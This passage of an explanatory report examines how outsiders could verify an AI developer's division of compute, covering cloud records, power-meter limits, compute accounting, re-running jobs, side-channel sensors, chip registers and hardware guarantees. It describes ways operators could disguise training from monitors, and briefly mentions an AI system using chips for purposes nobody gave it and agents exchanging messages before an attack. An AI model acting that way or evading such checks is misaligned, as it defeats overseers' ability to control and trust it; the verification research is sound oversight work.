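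A cloud company could probably use these records to tell a large training run from large-scale inference and estimate how much compute each took. That would be a rough check on how a developer divides its compute between training and serving users, though reinforcement learning would be hard to classify because it combines training with inference. But the cloud company couldn't tell which model was running or what the work was for.

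| Company | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | How many chips it sold, and to which direct buyers | When the chips start running, and often who uses them |
| Cloud company | Each customer's chips, hours and power draw | The customer's models and purposes, and its chips at other cloud companies |
| Developer | Its own models, jobs and purposes | How much compute everyone else uses |

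OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. So no single cloud company can work out either developer's total. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips from one company and 100,000 from another, and one of its projects uses 3,000 chips, all from the first. The project uses 2% of the developer's chips. Even if the first company could recognise the project, it would see it using 6% of the chips it rents to that developer, and the second company would not see the project at all.

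A cloud company may not know who the final user is. In early 2026 CoreWeave got 45% of its revenue from one customer, which Epoch AI believes is Microsoft. Microsoft is a cloud company too, so if it rented those chips to a developer, CoreWeave would still bill Microsoft. Nvidia is further from the user. Its annual report mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words, but can't tell whether it accounted for more than 10% of Nvidia's revenue.

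If all the cloud companies pooled their records, they could estimate a developer's share of world compute much better than Epoch AI can, although the world total would remain uncertain. The pooled records would be little help in estimating how the developer divides its compute among its systems, or how much of each system's work users see. The main exception is a model that a cloud company offers through its own service, since the company then knows which model its chips are running. Such services account for only about 10% of Anthropic's compute.

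With Google, the obstacle to checking is secrecy rather than scattered records. Google owns the chips, runs the cloud business and develops Gemini, so it could calculate Google DeepMind's compute from its own records, but it hasn't published the figure.

### Commercial reasons for secrecy

A detailed breakdown of a developer's compute would show its rivals which research it favours and how much it spends on serving customers. Some of those rivals also own the chips it uses. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and SpaceX, which make the competing models Gemini and Grok, so it has a strong reason to keep its code and job records from them.

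Technical readings can reveal trade secrets even without access to the code. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic field or energy readings. A developer could therefore have good reason to withhold detailed power data from outsiders, even if it were willing to disclose its total compute.

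The figures companies choose to publish may be accurate, but they often aren't the ones an outsider needs to calculate a share. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised its AI lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher" without making clear who counts as a researcher. SpaceX's stock market filing combines cloud computing with other infrastructure costs. Partly for that reason, Epoch AI's estimate of the chips SpaceXAI used outside its main data centres at the end of 2025 ranges from 30,000 to 120,000 H100e. Google's 2025 energy figure for Gemini covers only text prompts, and Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) pointed out that it leaves out image and video generation.

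### Declared and executed operations

Even if a developer declares an operation count for a training run, the chips may have performed many more operations, because training software often recalculates intermediate results to save memory. For example, the chips might have executed 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a run declared at 10²⁵.

Both numbers would be correct. The smaller one counts the operations that the model's mathematics requires, and the larger one counts everything the chips did. MFU, the usual measure of utilisation in training, leaves out the repeated operations, while hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) includes them, so:

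$$\text{executed operations} = \text{declared operations} \times \frac{\text{HFU}}{\text{MFU}}$$

An HFU of 60% and an MFU of 40% would give the ratio of 1.5 in this example. Repeating the whole forward pass once gives a ratio of 8 to 6, or about 1.33.

An outsider who counted executed operations and subtracted the declared ones would find 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with no declared use. At 40% utilisation, that is about 3.5 million H100-hours, the amount that 2% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply in four days. Yet the developer would have followed the European Commission's guidelines, which let it leave recomputation out of the declared total. The outsider would need details of the training software to tell recomputation from undeclared work.

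Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that HFU and MFU are equal by default during inference, when a model is only generating output. But they add that outsiders have no simple way to find a chip's rate of computation, because utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. Two bills for 1,000 chip-hours could therefore cover amounts of work that differ 90-fold. Chip-hours are much easier to check, since cloud companies already charge for them, so an outsider has a better chance of checking a share of capacity than a share of work done.

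### Why electricity does not settle the matter

Without the company's records, outsiders cannot work out the number of operations from a power meter reading, because the energy used per operation varies widely.

Kimpson and colleagues measured this variation on Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip. They had it multiply matrices of a fixed size, so they knew exactly how many operations it performed. They tried 60 combinations of number format, values and memory use, and compared the highest and lowest energy per operation for each factor while holding the other two fixed:

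| What varies | Highest energy per operation divided by lowest |
|---|---:|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 |
| The values multiplied | 1.88 |
| Where the chip keeps the data | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage (estimated, not measured) | about 1.5 |

The format matters most because longer numbers need wider circuits. The values matter because a chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, and multiplying zeros causes little switching. The location of the data made almost no difference in this test, but Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger effect in work that depends on moving data, as inference often does.

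Across all the combinations, an operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). One kilowatt-hour could therefore power anywhere from 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a range of about 25 times.

Baker and colleagues describe further complications. When a chip's clock speeds up, its operations per second rise in proportion, but its power draw rises faster. Cooling also affects throughput, which Meta saw vary by 1 to 2% with the time of day while training Llama 3. A power reading may therefore give only a "menu of options" for the number of operations, such as one if the chip was training a model and another if it was running one.

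The error also depends on where the meters are placed. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but their readings include the energy used by ordinary processors, networking and cooling, which an outsider would have to estimate and subtract. Measuring each AI chip separately avoids most of that error, but it may require changes to the servers and thousands of additional devices.

### How much work a power reading leaves open

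Kimpson and colleagues turned this uncertainty into a limit. Their calculation gives the largest amount of undeclared work that a power reading can't exclude. It assumes an accurate meter and that the declared work really ran, in the number format the operator declared. The A100 values below are for declared work in 16-bit format and possible undeclared work in 8-bit format:

| Symbol | Meaning | A100 value |
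|---|---|---:|
| $C_{\text{max}}$ | Operations the chip could perform in the period at its peak speed in the declared format | 312 trillion per second |
| $C_{\text{dec}}$ | Declared operations | varies |
| $h$ | Declared operations as a fraction of the maximum, $C_{\text{dec}}/C_{\text{max}}$ | 0 to 1 |
| $r_{\text{hi}}$, $r_{\text{lo}}$ | Highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
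| $r_{\text{und}}$ | Lowest plausible energy per undeclared operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| $\Delta E_0$ | Uncertainty in the overhead, the energy the chip uses whether or not it is computing | 41.2 joules per second |
| $\gamma$ | Peak speed in the undeclared format divided by peak speed in the declared format | 2 |
| $\beta$ | Largest amount of undeclared work the reading can't exclude, as a fraction of $C_{\text{max}}$ | the result |

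The first limit is energy. If the chip did only the declared work, that work could have used as much as $r_{\text{hi}}$ per operation, on top of the highest plausible overhead. But it could also have used as little as $r_{\text{lo}}$ per operation, with the lowest overhead. A reading anywhere between these extremes is compatible with no undeclared work at all, so the difference between them is energy that the outsider can't assign to anything:

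$$\text{unexplained energy} = (r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}) \times C_{\text{dec}} + \Delta E_0$$

Dividing this by $r_{\text{und}}$ gives the largest number of undeclared operations it could have powered. Dividing again by $C_{\text{max}}$ expresses that number as a fraction of the chip's capacity:

$$\text{energy limit} = h \times \frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{und}}} + \frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{und}} \times C_{\text{max}}}$$

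For the A100, this comes to about 2.14*h* + 0.26. More declared work raises the energy limit because each declared operation adds to the uncertainty.

The second limit is spare capacity. Even at peak speed, the declared work takes up at least a fraction *h* of the period, which leaves at most 1 − *h* for anything else. Since the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the capacity limit is γ(1 − *h*), or 2(1 − *h*). Undeclared work needs both energy and time, so the smaller limit applies:

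$$\beta = \min\left[\text{energy limit},\ \gamma(1-h)\right]$$

| Declared work as a share of capacity (*h*) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 2.29 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the worst case, the undeclared work equals 1.16 times the chip's capacity. This happens when the declared work uses 42% of that capacity, which is awkward for anyone checking a training run because engineers aim for utilisation of just over 40%. The ratio can exceed 1 because it compares 8-bit operations with a capacity measured in slower 16-bit ones. If the undeclared work also had to be 16-bit, the worst case would be 0.66.

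A longer measurement wouldn't reduce the uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how much energy each operation took. It would average out random errors, but the calculation already leaves those out.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it sets every uncertain quantity to its least favourable value at once, a combination that may never occur on a real chip. Using the speeds Kimpson and colleagues' programs reached, instead of Nvidia's published peaks, lowers the worst case to 0.91. But in a test on another A100, they matched the energy use of two runs closely enough to pass their check, even though one run performed extra operations equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

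### What more information would add

Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how far the worst case falls as the outsider learns or assumes more. Each row below keeps everything in the rows above it:

| What the outsider knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---:|
| The power reading and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
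| That any undeclared work would resemble two language-model workloads they measured | 0.071 |
| That the chip's overhead is that of a working chip, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The worst case falls to 0.34 only if the outsider knows the chip's clock speed, which no outsider can yet observe without relying on the operator. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the worst case at about 1. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the outsider's chips use almost the same energy per operation as the operator's. Four A100s matched to within 2 to 3%, but a larger difference between chips from different makers could raise the figure to about 0.54.

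The fall to 0.071 comes from assuming that the undeclared work needs as much energy per operation as a language model, not from measuring that work. The original 0.51 picojoules is the energy per operation for multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. Running part of a real language model took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same unexplained energy could power only a fifth as many operations. The assumption is reasonable if the concern is a hidden language model, but other useful work might need less energy.

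The last step is small. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, and the lowest readings came from a chip that hadn't started any program. Excluding those readings reduces the uncertainty in the overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. If the outsider could measure the overhead directly, β would fall to 0.030.

### Testing a claim of 2%

Suppose a developer says that one use takes 2% of its fleet's chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the work done in those hours is only 0.8% of the operations the fleet could perform at its peak. Even 0.059, the result with all the additional information, is more than seven times that. The result is far worse with only the power reading and the number format. β then falls below 2% only when the declared work uses more than 99% of the chip's capacity, far above the utilisation developers achieve.

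Of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, 5.9% would be about 103,000 H100e and 2% would be 34,800. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues tested one GPU model and have no version of the formula for a whole data centre. Newer chips could give a higher or lower figure. A larger fleet wouldn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate, since an error in the assumed energy per operation could skew the estimate in the same direction for every chip.

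A power meter can still show whether a server is busy. Baker and colleagues suggest that a meter on each server could help count the hours its AI chips are in use. If the operator kept separate servers for the 2% use, the meters could show how many of the fleet's busy hours came from those servers. They couldn't show whether the use also ran elsewhere, or whether those servers did other work. Even this partial check would fail for hidden reasoning, because the same chips produce the reasoning and the visible answers, often for many users at once.

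## What an outside verification system would need

Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking an operator's figures into four parts. The verifier has to confirm that the operator's declared jobs ran as described, that those jobs meet any rules that apply, that the known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that the operator has no hidden data centres. A power meter alone can't confirm all of this. An operator who wanted to cheat would target the part that was easiest to get around, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest part.

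Their plan is meant to help governments check each other's compliance with AI agreements, and it covers only jobs that use thousands of chips for months. Checking one system's share of compute would need the same foundations, plus a reliable label on each job showing its purpose and the system it serves.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated how feasible the main components are and how long each would take to prepare. The times count from November 2024 and assume strong political support:

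| Component | What it can establish | What it has to assume | Feasibility and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with inspections | Who has which chips, and where | Few chips escape the register | High, under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | How much of a site's activity the declared jobs explain | A good estimate of how efficiently the jobs ran | Medium, under 1 year |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | That declared jobs ran as described | A cluster of chips that both sides trust | Medium, 1–5 years |
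| Sensors compared with recordings of approved work | That chips are doing the declared kinds of work | Honest recordings and untouched sensors | High, under 2 years |
| Tamper-proof hardware around the chips | Which code and data the chips processed | Nobody can secretly alter the hardware | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know about the jobs | Staff know of a violation and will report it | High, under 1 year |

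Baker and colleagues agree that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon. They expect operators could get around the chip-based and sensor-based checks until researchers make substantial progress on them.

### Registering the chips

A register lists who owns each AI chip and where it is, and owners update it when they sell or move one. Inspectors can visit data centres and use chip identifiers to look for a random sample of the listed chips. If 1% of the chips were missing, inspectors checking 300 would have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. Cameras and guarded exits could show whether chips leave between visits.

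A complete register would remove much of the guesswork from estimates of the world's compute, because it would count installed chips instead of inferring their number from sales. But some chips might never be registered. Scher and Thiergart think that following chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips, while an operator might split a large training run among many small sites. However, millions of AI chips were already in use when they wrote, and they knew of no central record of them.

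Satellite images can reveal a large new building but are unlikely to show whether it holds AI chips. There may still be witnesses to a site that satellites would miss. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which only a few companies have experience building.

Servers at known places could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take two to four years to prepare, mainly because of security. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint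 of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

### Accounting for one site

Once the verifier knows which chips a site has, it can use **compute accounting** to compare their total activity with the declared jobs. In one version described by Baker and colleagues, electricity meters on the servers count the hours in which the chips are active. The verifier then calculates how many of those hours each declared job explains:

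$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{best achievable utilisation}}$$

The verifier assumes high utilisation because otherwise an operator could run its declared jobs more efficiently than it admitted and use the spare hours for something else.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and the verifier examines 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The meters show that the chips were active for 6.48 million of them. The operator declares a training run of 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, and inference at 10%. The verifier judges that the best achievable rates were 45% and 12%:

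| Chip-hours (millions) | Operator's account | Verifier's cautious account |
|---|---:|---:|
| Idle | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Training run | 4.00 | 3.56 |
| Inference | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| Unexplained | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Total capacity | 7.20 | 7.20 |

The unexplained part is 1% of capacity in the operator's account and 13% in the verifier's, even if the operator is entirely honest.

The declared jobs also have to be real. Suppose the verifier divides them into 100,000 equal pieces, re-runs 300 chosen at random, and finds that all of them match. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the pieces were false, in which case false pieces would add at most 0.06 million chip-hours to the unexplained part. The re-runs would take about 19,200 chip-hours, so 27 H100s could finish them in a month.

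That leaves up to 0.98 million chip-hours in doubt. At 40% utilisation, they could supply 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The verifier could therefore rule out a secret training run at the EU threshold at this site during the month. It couldn't confirm a claim that unassigned work took less than 2% of the site's capacity, because 2% is only 0.14 million chip-hours.

A better estimate of the best achievable utilisation would help a lot. If the verifier could show that the limits were 41% and 10.5%, its unexplained figure would fall from 0.92 million to 0.29 million, or 4% of capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest modelling the jobs in detail, or helping operators reach the efficiency that the verifier assumes. In an agreement between rival countries, that help would also give technology to a rival. An operator might still overstate the work behind its declared jobs,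 so the verifier also has to look for repeated or unnecessary computation.

### Re-running declared work

To make a training run checkable, the operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals. The verifier picks two consecutive copies at random, repeats the training from the earlier one with the same data and code, and checks whether this produces the later one. For inference, the verifier reruns a random sample of requests.

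An honest operator's results may not match exactly, because they can depend on the type of chip and on small random differences in how it calculates. Baker and colleagues think operators can control the random differences with little overhead for inference. In some training experiments, the differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. Baker and colleagues also discuss how an operator might produce convincing records of work that never happened. Researchers have proposed defences against the methods they know of, but have tested these defences only in limited experiments.

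The largest practical obstacle is the cluster used to repeat the work, because the operator would have to hand over its code and model, which are among its most valuable secrets. In Baker and colleagues' design, the verifier supplies and guards the chips, while the operator controls what information leaves the building, which might be only a pass or fail result.

Re-running requests could also help measure hidden reasoning, which a power meter can't separate from visible answers. If the operator keeps full records, repeating a random sample of requests would confirm how many reasoning and answer tokens the model wrote. The verifier would still have to trust the operator's record of who sent each request and why.

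### Sensors outside the operator's control

An operator's own telemetry is weak evidence for an outsider, because the operator could forge the readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a separate current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads.

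A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognise when power draw dipped briefly during the optimiser update, the step that changes the model's parameters. Keeping only one reading in 256 barely changed the results, so a much slower sensor might be enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in one of four ways. The disguises slowed the training by 28 to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on recordings of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three disguises, but only 48 to 88% under the hardest. Adding a test for the optimiser update raised that to at least 98%. All these experiments used a single chip, and a verifier would need physical access to every chip it wanted to monitor this way.

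Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, asked whether a chip was doing anything other than its declared work. Kimpson recorded the supply current of an H200 in three states (idle, reading prompts and generating text) and fitted a model to those recordings. The method needs no examples of training. The monitor compares each new five-second stretch with the recordings and raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive stretches look unfamiliar.

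The recordings totaled 23.4 hours. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training inside declared inference, some only five seconds long. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate for a busy chip is very uncertain, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the test. The test also used a single small model with 168 million parameters, while a commercial operator might have to record hundreds of different workloads.

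The recordings of approved work are the main weakness. If one is missing, the monitor may raise constant alarms, so the verifier at least knows that something is wrong. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can fail to flag later training. With recordings from only one session, the monitor also flagged 29% of normal text generation on other days. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings, spreading them over several sessions, and testing the monitor with known training that closely resembles the declared work.

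A meter for a whole data centre would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. During a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. The method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for this rhythm and follows it as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less.

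The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still detected 87% of the disguised runs, and in a small experiment disguised training needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. But the power data came from a model, not from a real data centre, and the model's treatment of inference has not been checked against measurements. Some ordinary inference, such as processing large batches of documents, might produce a rhythm similar to that of training.

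The method would also be little use for finding a small share. In the simulations, the run to be detected had 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. Four smaller training jobs, each with about 1.25%, always ran in the background, even in tests where the correct answer was that nothing was wrong.

Even a perfect outside sensor would detect only the type of work a chip was doing, not the purpose of the work or which AI system it was for. The operator's own readings have the same limit.

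### Checks inside chips and networks

A chip could itself provide evidence of which model it ran. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software could sign a record of the code, model and data behind each result. A verifier could add up the chip-hours in these signed records for each model, which would be much better evidence of one system's share than power readings. The records would not include the reason for using the model.

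The records are hard to secure against the chip's owner. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technology of this kind in 2024, according to an Intel count that Baker and colleagues cite. Nvidia's version, Confidential Computing, is not designed to resist advanced physical attacks, according to Scher and Thiergart. Manufacturers often can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

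*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate security processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. This "guarantee processor" would monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. If someone tried to open the case, the processor would erase the secret keys and could also disable the chip. Processors in different cases could combine their records to prove, for instance, that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number or the code. In principle, the same approach could certify how many chip-hours each model used.

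Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of such a system is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to check only simpler rules. Scher and Thiergart think one form could be fitted to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

A verifier could also monitor the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each device would record a hash, a short code calculated from the data that passes through. An auditor could later ask the operator for the original data, and the operator couldn't substitute other data without changing the hash. This would make it much harder to send out the results of undeclared work.

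The devices are useful only if the operator has no other way to send data. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, explains that the devices have to intercept all or almost all communication. They also can't reveal work whose results stay inside the data centre. Monitoring the traffic between individual chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues expect it to require redesigned hardware.

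Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler use of the network: limiting how much data can move between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the rest. The group could still generate text for users, but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. This approach would rule out large training runs but wouldn't measure how much the chips do of anything else, and new ways of training across slow connections could defeat it.

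### Inspectors and whistleblowers

People are the best source of evidence about what a computing job is for. An engineer may know that a job with a harmless label was for a secret project, and no sensor could reveal that. Large AI projects also have many potential witnesses. Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator regularly send staff to an office that the verifier controls. Because everyone would go, a visit wouldn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. The verifier could show employees some of the operator's declarations and ask whether they were accurate. Even someone unaware of a violation might then notice a wrong figure. Rewards for whistleblowers could also help; the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million in 2023.

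An operator could limit a secret project to a few loyal people, and as AI takes over more of the research, there may be fewer people to ask. Whistleblowers are also less helpful when an AI system uses chips for a purpose nobody gave it than when managers hide a project, because perhaps nobody at the company knows about that use. An inspector would then need records of what the system did, including its code and tool use.

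Inspectors with that much access could start work without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments can often use access in place of technical tools that don't exist yet, though this means less secrecy.

### What law and industry provide at the end of 2026

The main reporting laws in the EU and the United States do not require developers to publish how they divide their compute among systems. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute used for training and the known or estimated energy consumption, and to give these records to the AI Office on request. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model's training compute reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. These disclosures provide an estimate of the compute used to train a model, but not of the compute used to run it or for the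 developer's other work.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of these developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. The law therefore covers internal use, but through risk assessments rather than chip-hours. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

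Location checks for AI chips have come mostly from concern about exports. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring them on export-controlled AI chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. Such software would help a company track its own chips, but a smuggler would have no reason to use it.

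There is strong evidence that AI chips are smuggled, but the scale is uncertain. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That many H100s would have been roughly 2% of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of that year. Omitting them would hardly change OpenAI's share, but they would be enough for a large hidden data centre.

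### Objections and replies

**Cost.** Putting a sensor on every chip would require making and installing millions of devices. A verifier could instead use one per server rack and accept larger errors. Re-running a small sample needs few chips. Research on these methods has been cheap so far. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware guarantees in 2024, less than one ten-thousandth of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Installing and guarding the equipment would cost far more, and there seems to be no good estimate of the total.

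Developers have good reason to worry that inspectors will learn their trade secrets, since even detailed power readings can reveal a model's design. The usual proposal is for equipment to keep the readings on site and release only the result of a check. Nuclear inspectors already read instruments under the supervision of the facility's owner. The approach is reasonable in principle, but it requires secure clusters and devices that both sides trust, which are among the least mature parts of the system.

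**Surveillance and control.** Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power. Hardware that blocks forbidden work would be especially sensitive, because whoever sets its rules could shut down other people's chips. They suggest limiting checks to very large clusters and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Petrie and colleagues add that anyone should be able to examine the designs. Measuring a share of compute requires only verification, so a system built for that purpose could leave out the ability to block work.

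Limiting the checks to large clusters protects ordinary users but lets small uses go unnoticed. A system designed to find thousands of chips running for months could not detect the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged before the attack on Hugging Face.

**Partial coverage.** Some countries may refuse to take part, and some chips will stay hidden. These gaps could defeat an agreement to limit AI development, because a secret project might be the one that matters most. They matter much less for estimating one system's share. In the worked example for OpenAI's main model, a perfect count of the world's running chips would barely narrow the range. Verified figures for how OpenAI divides its own compute would help much more, and getting them would require the cooperation of only OpenAI and its cloud providers.
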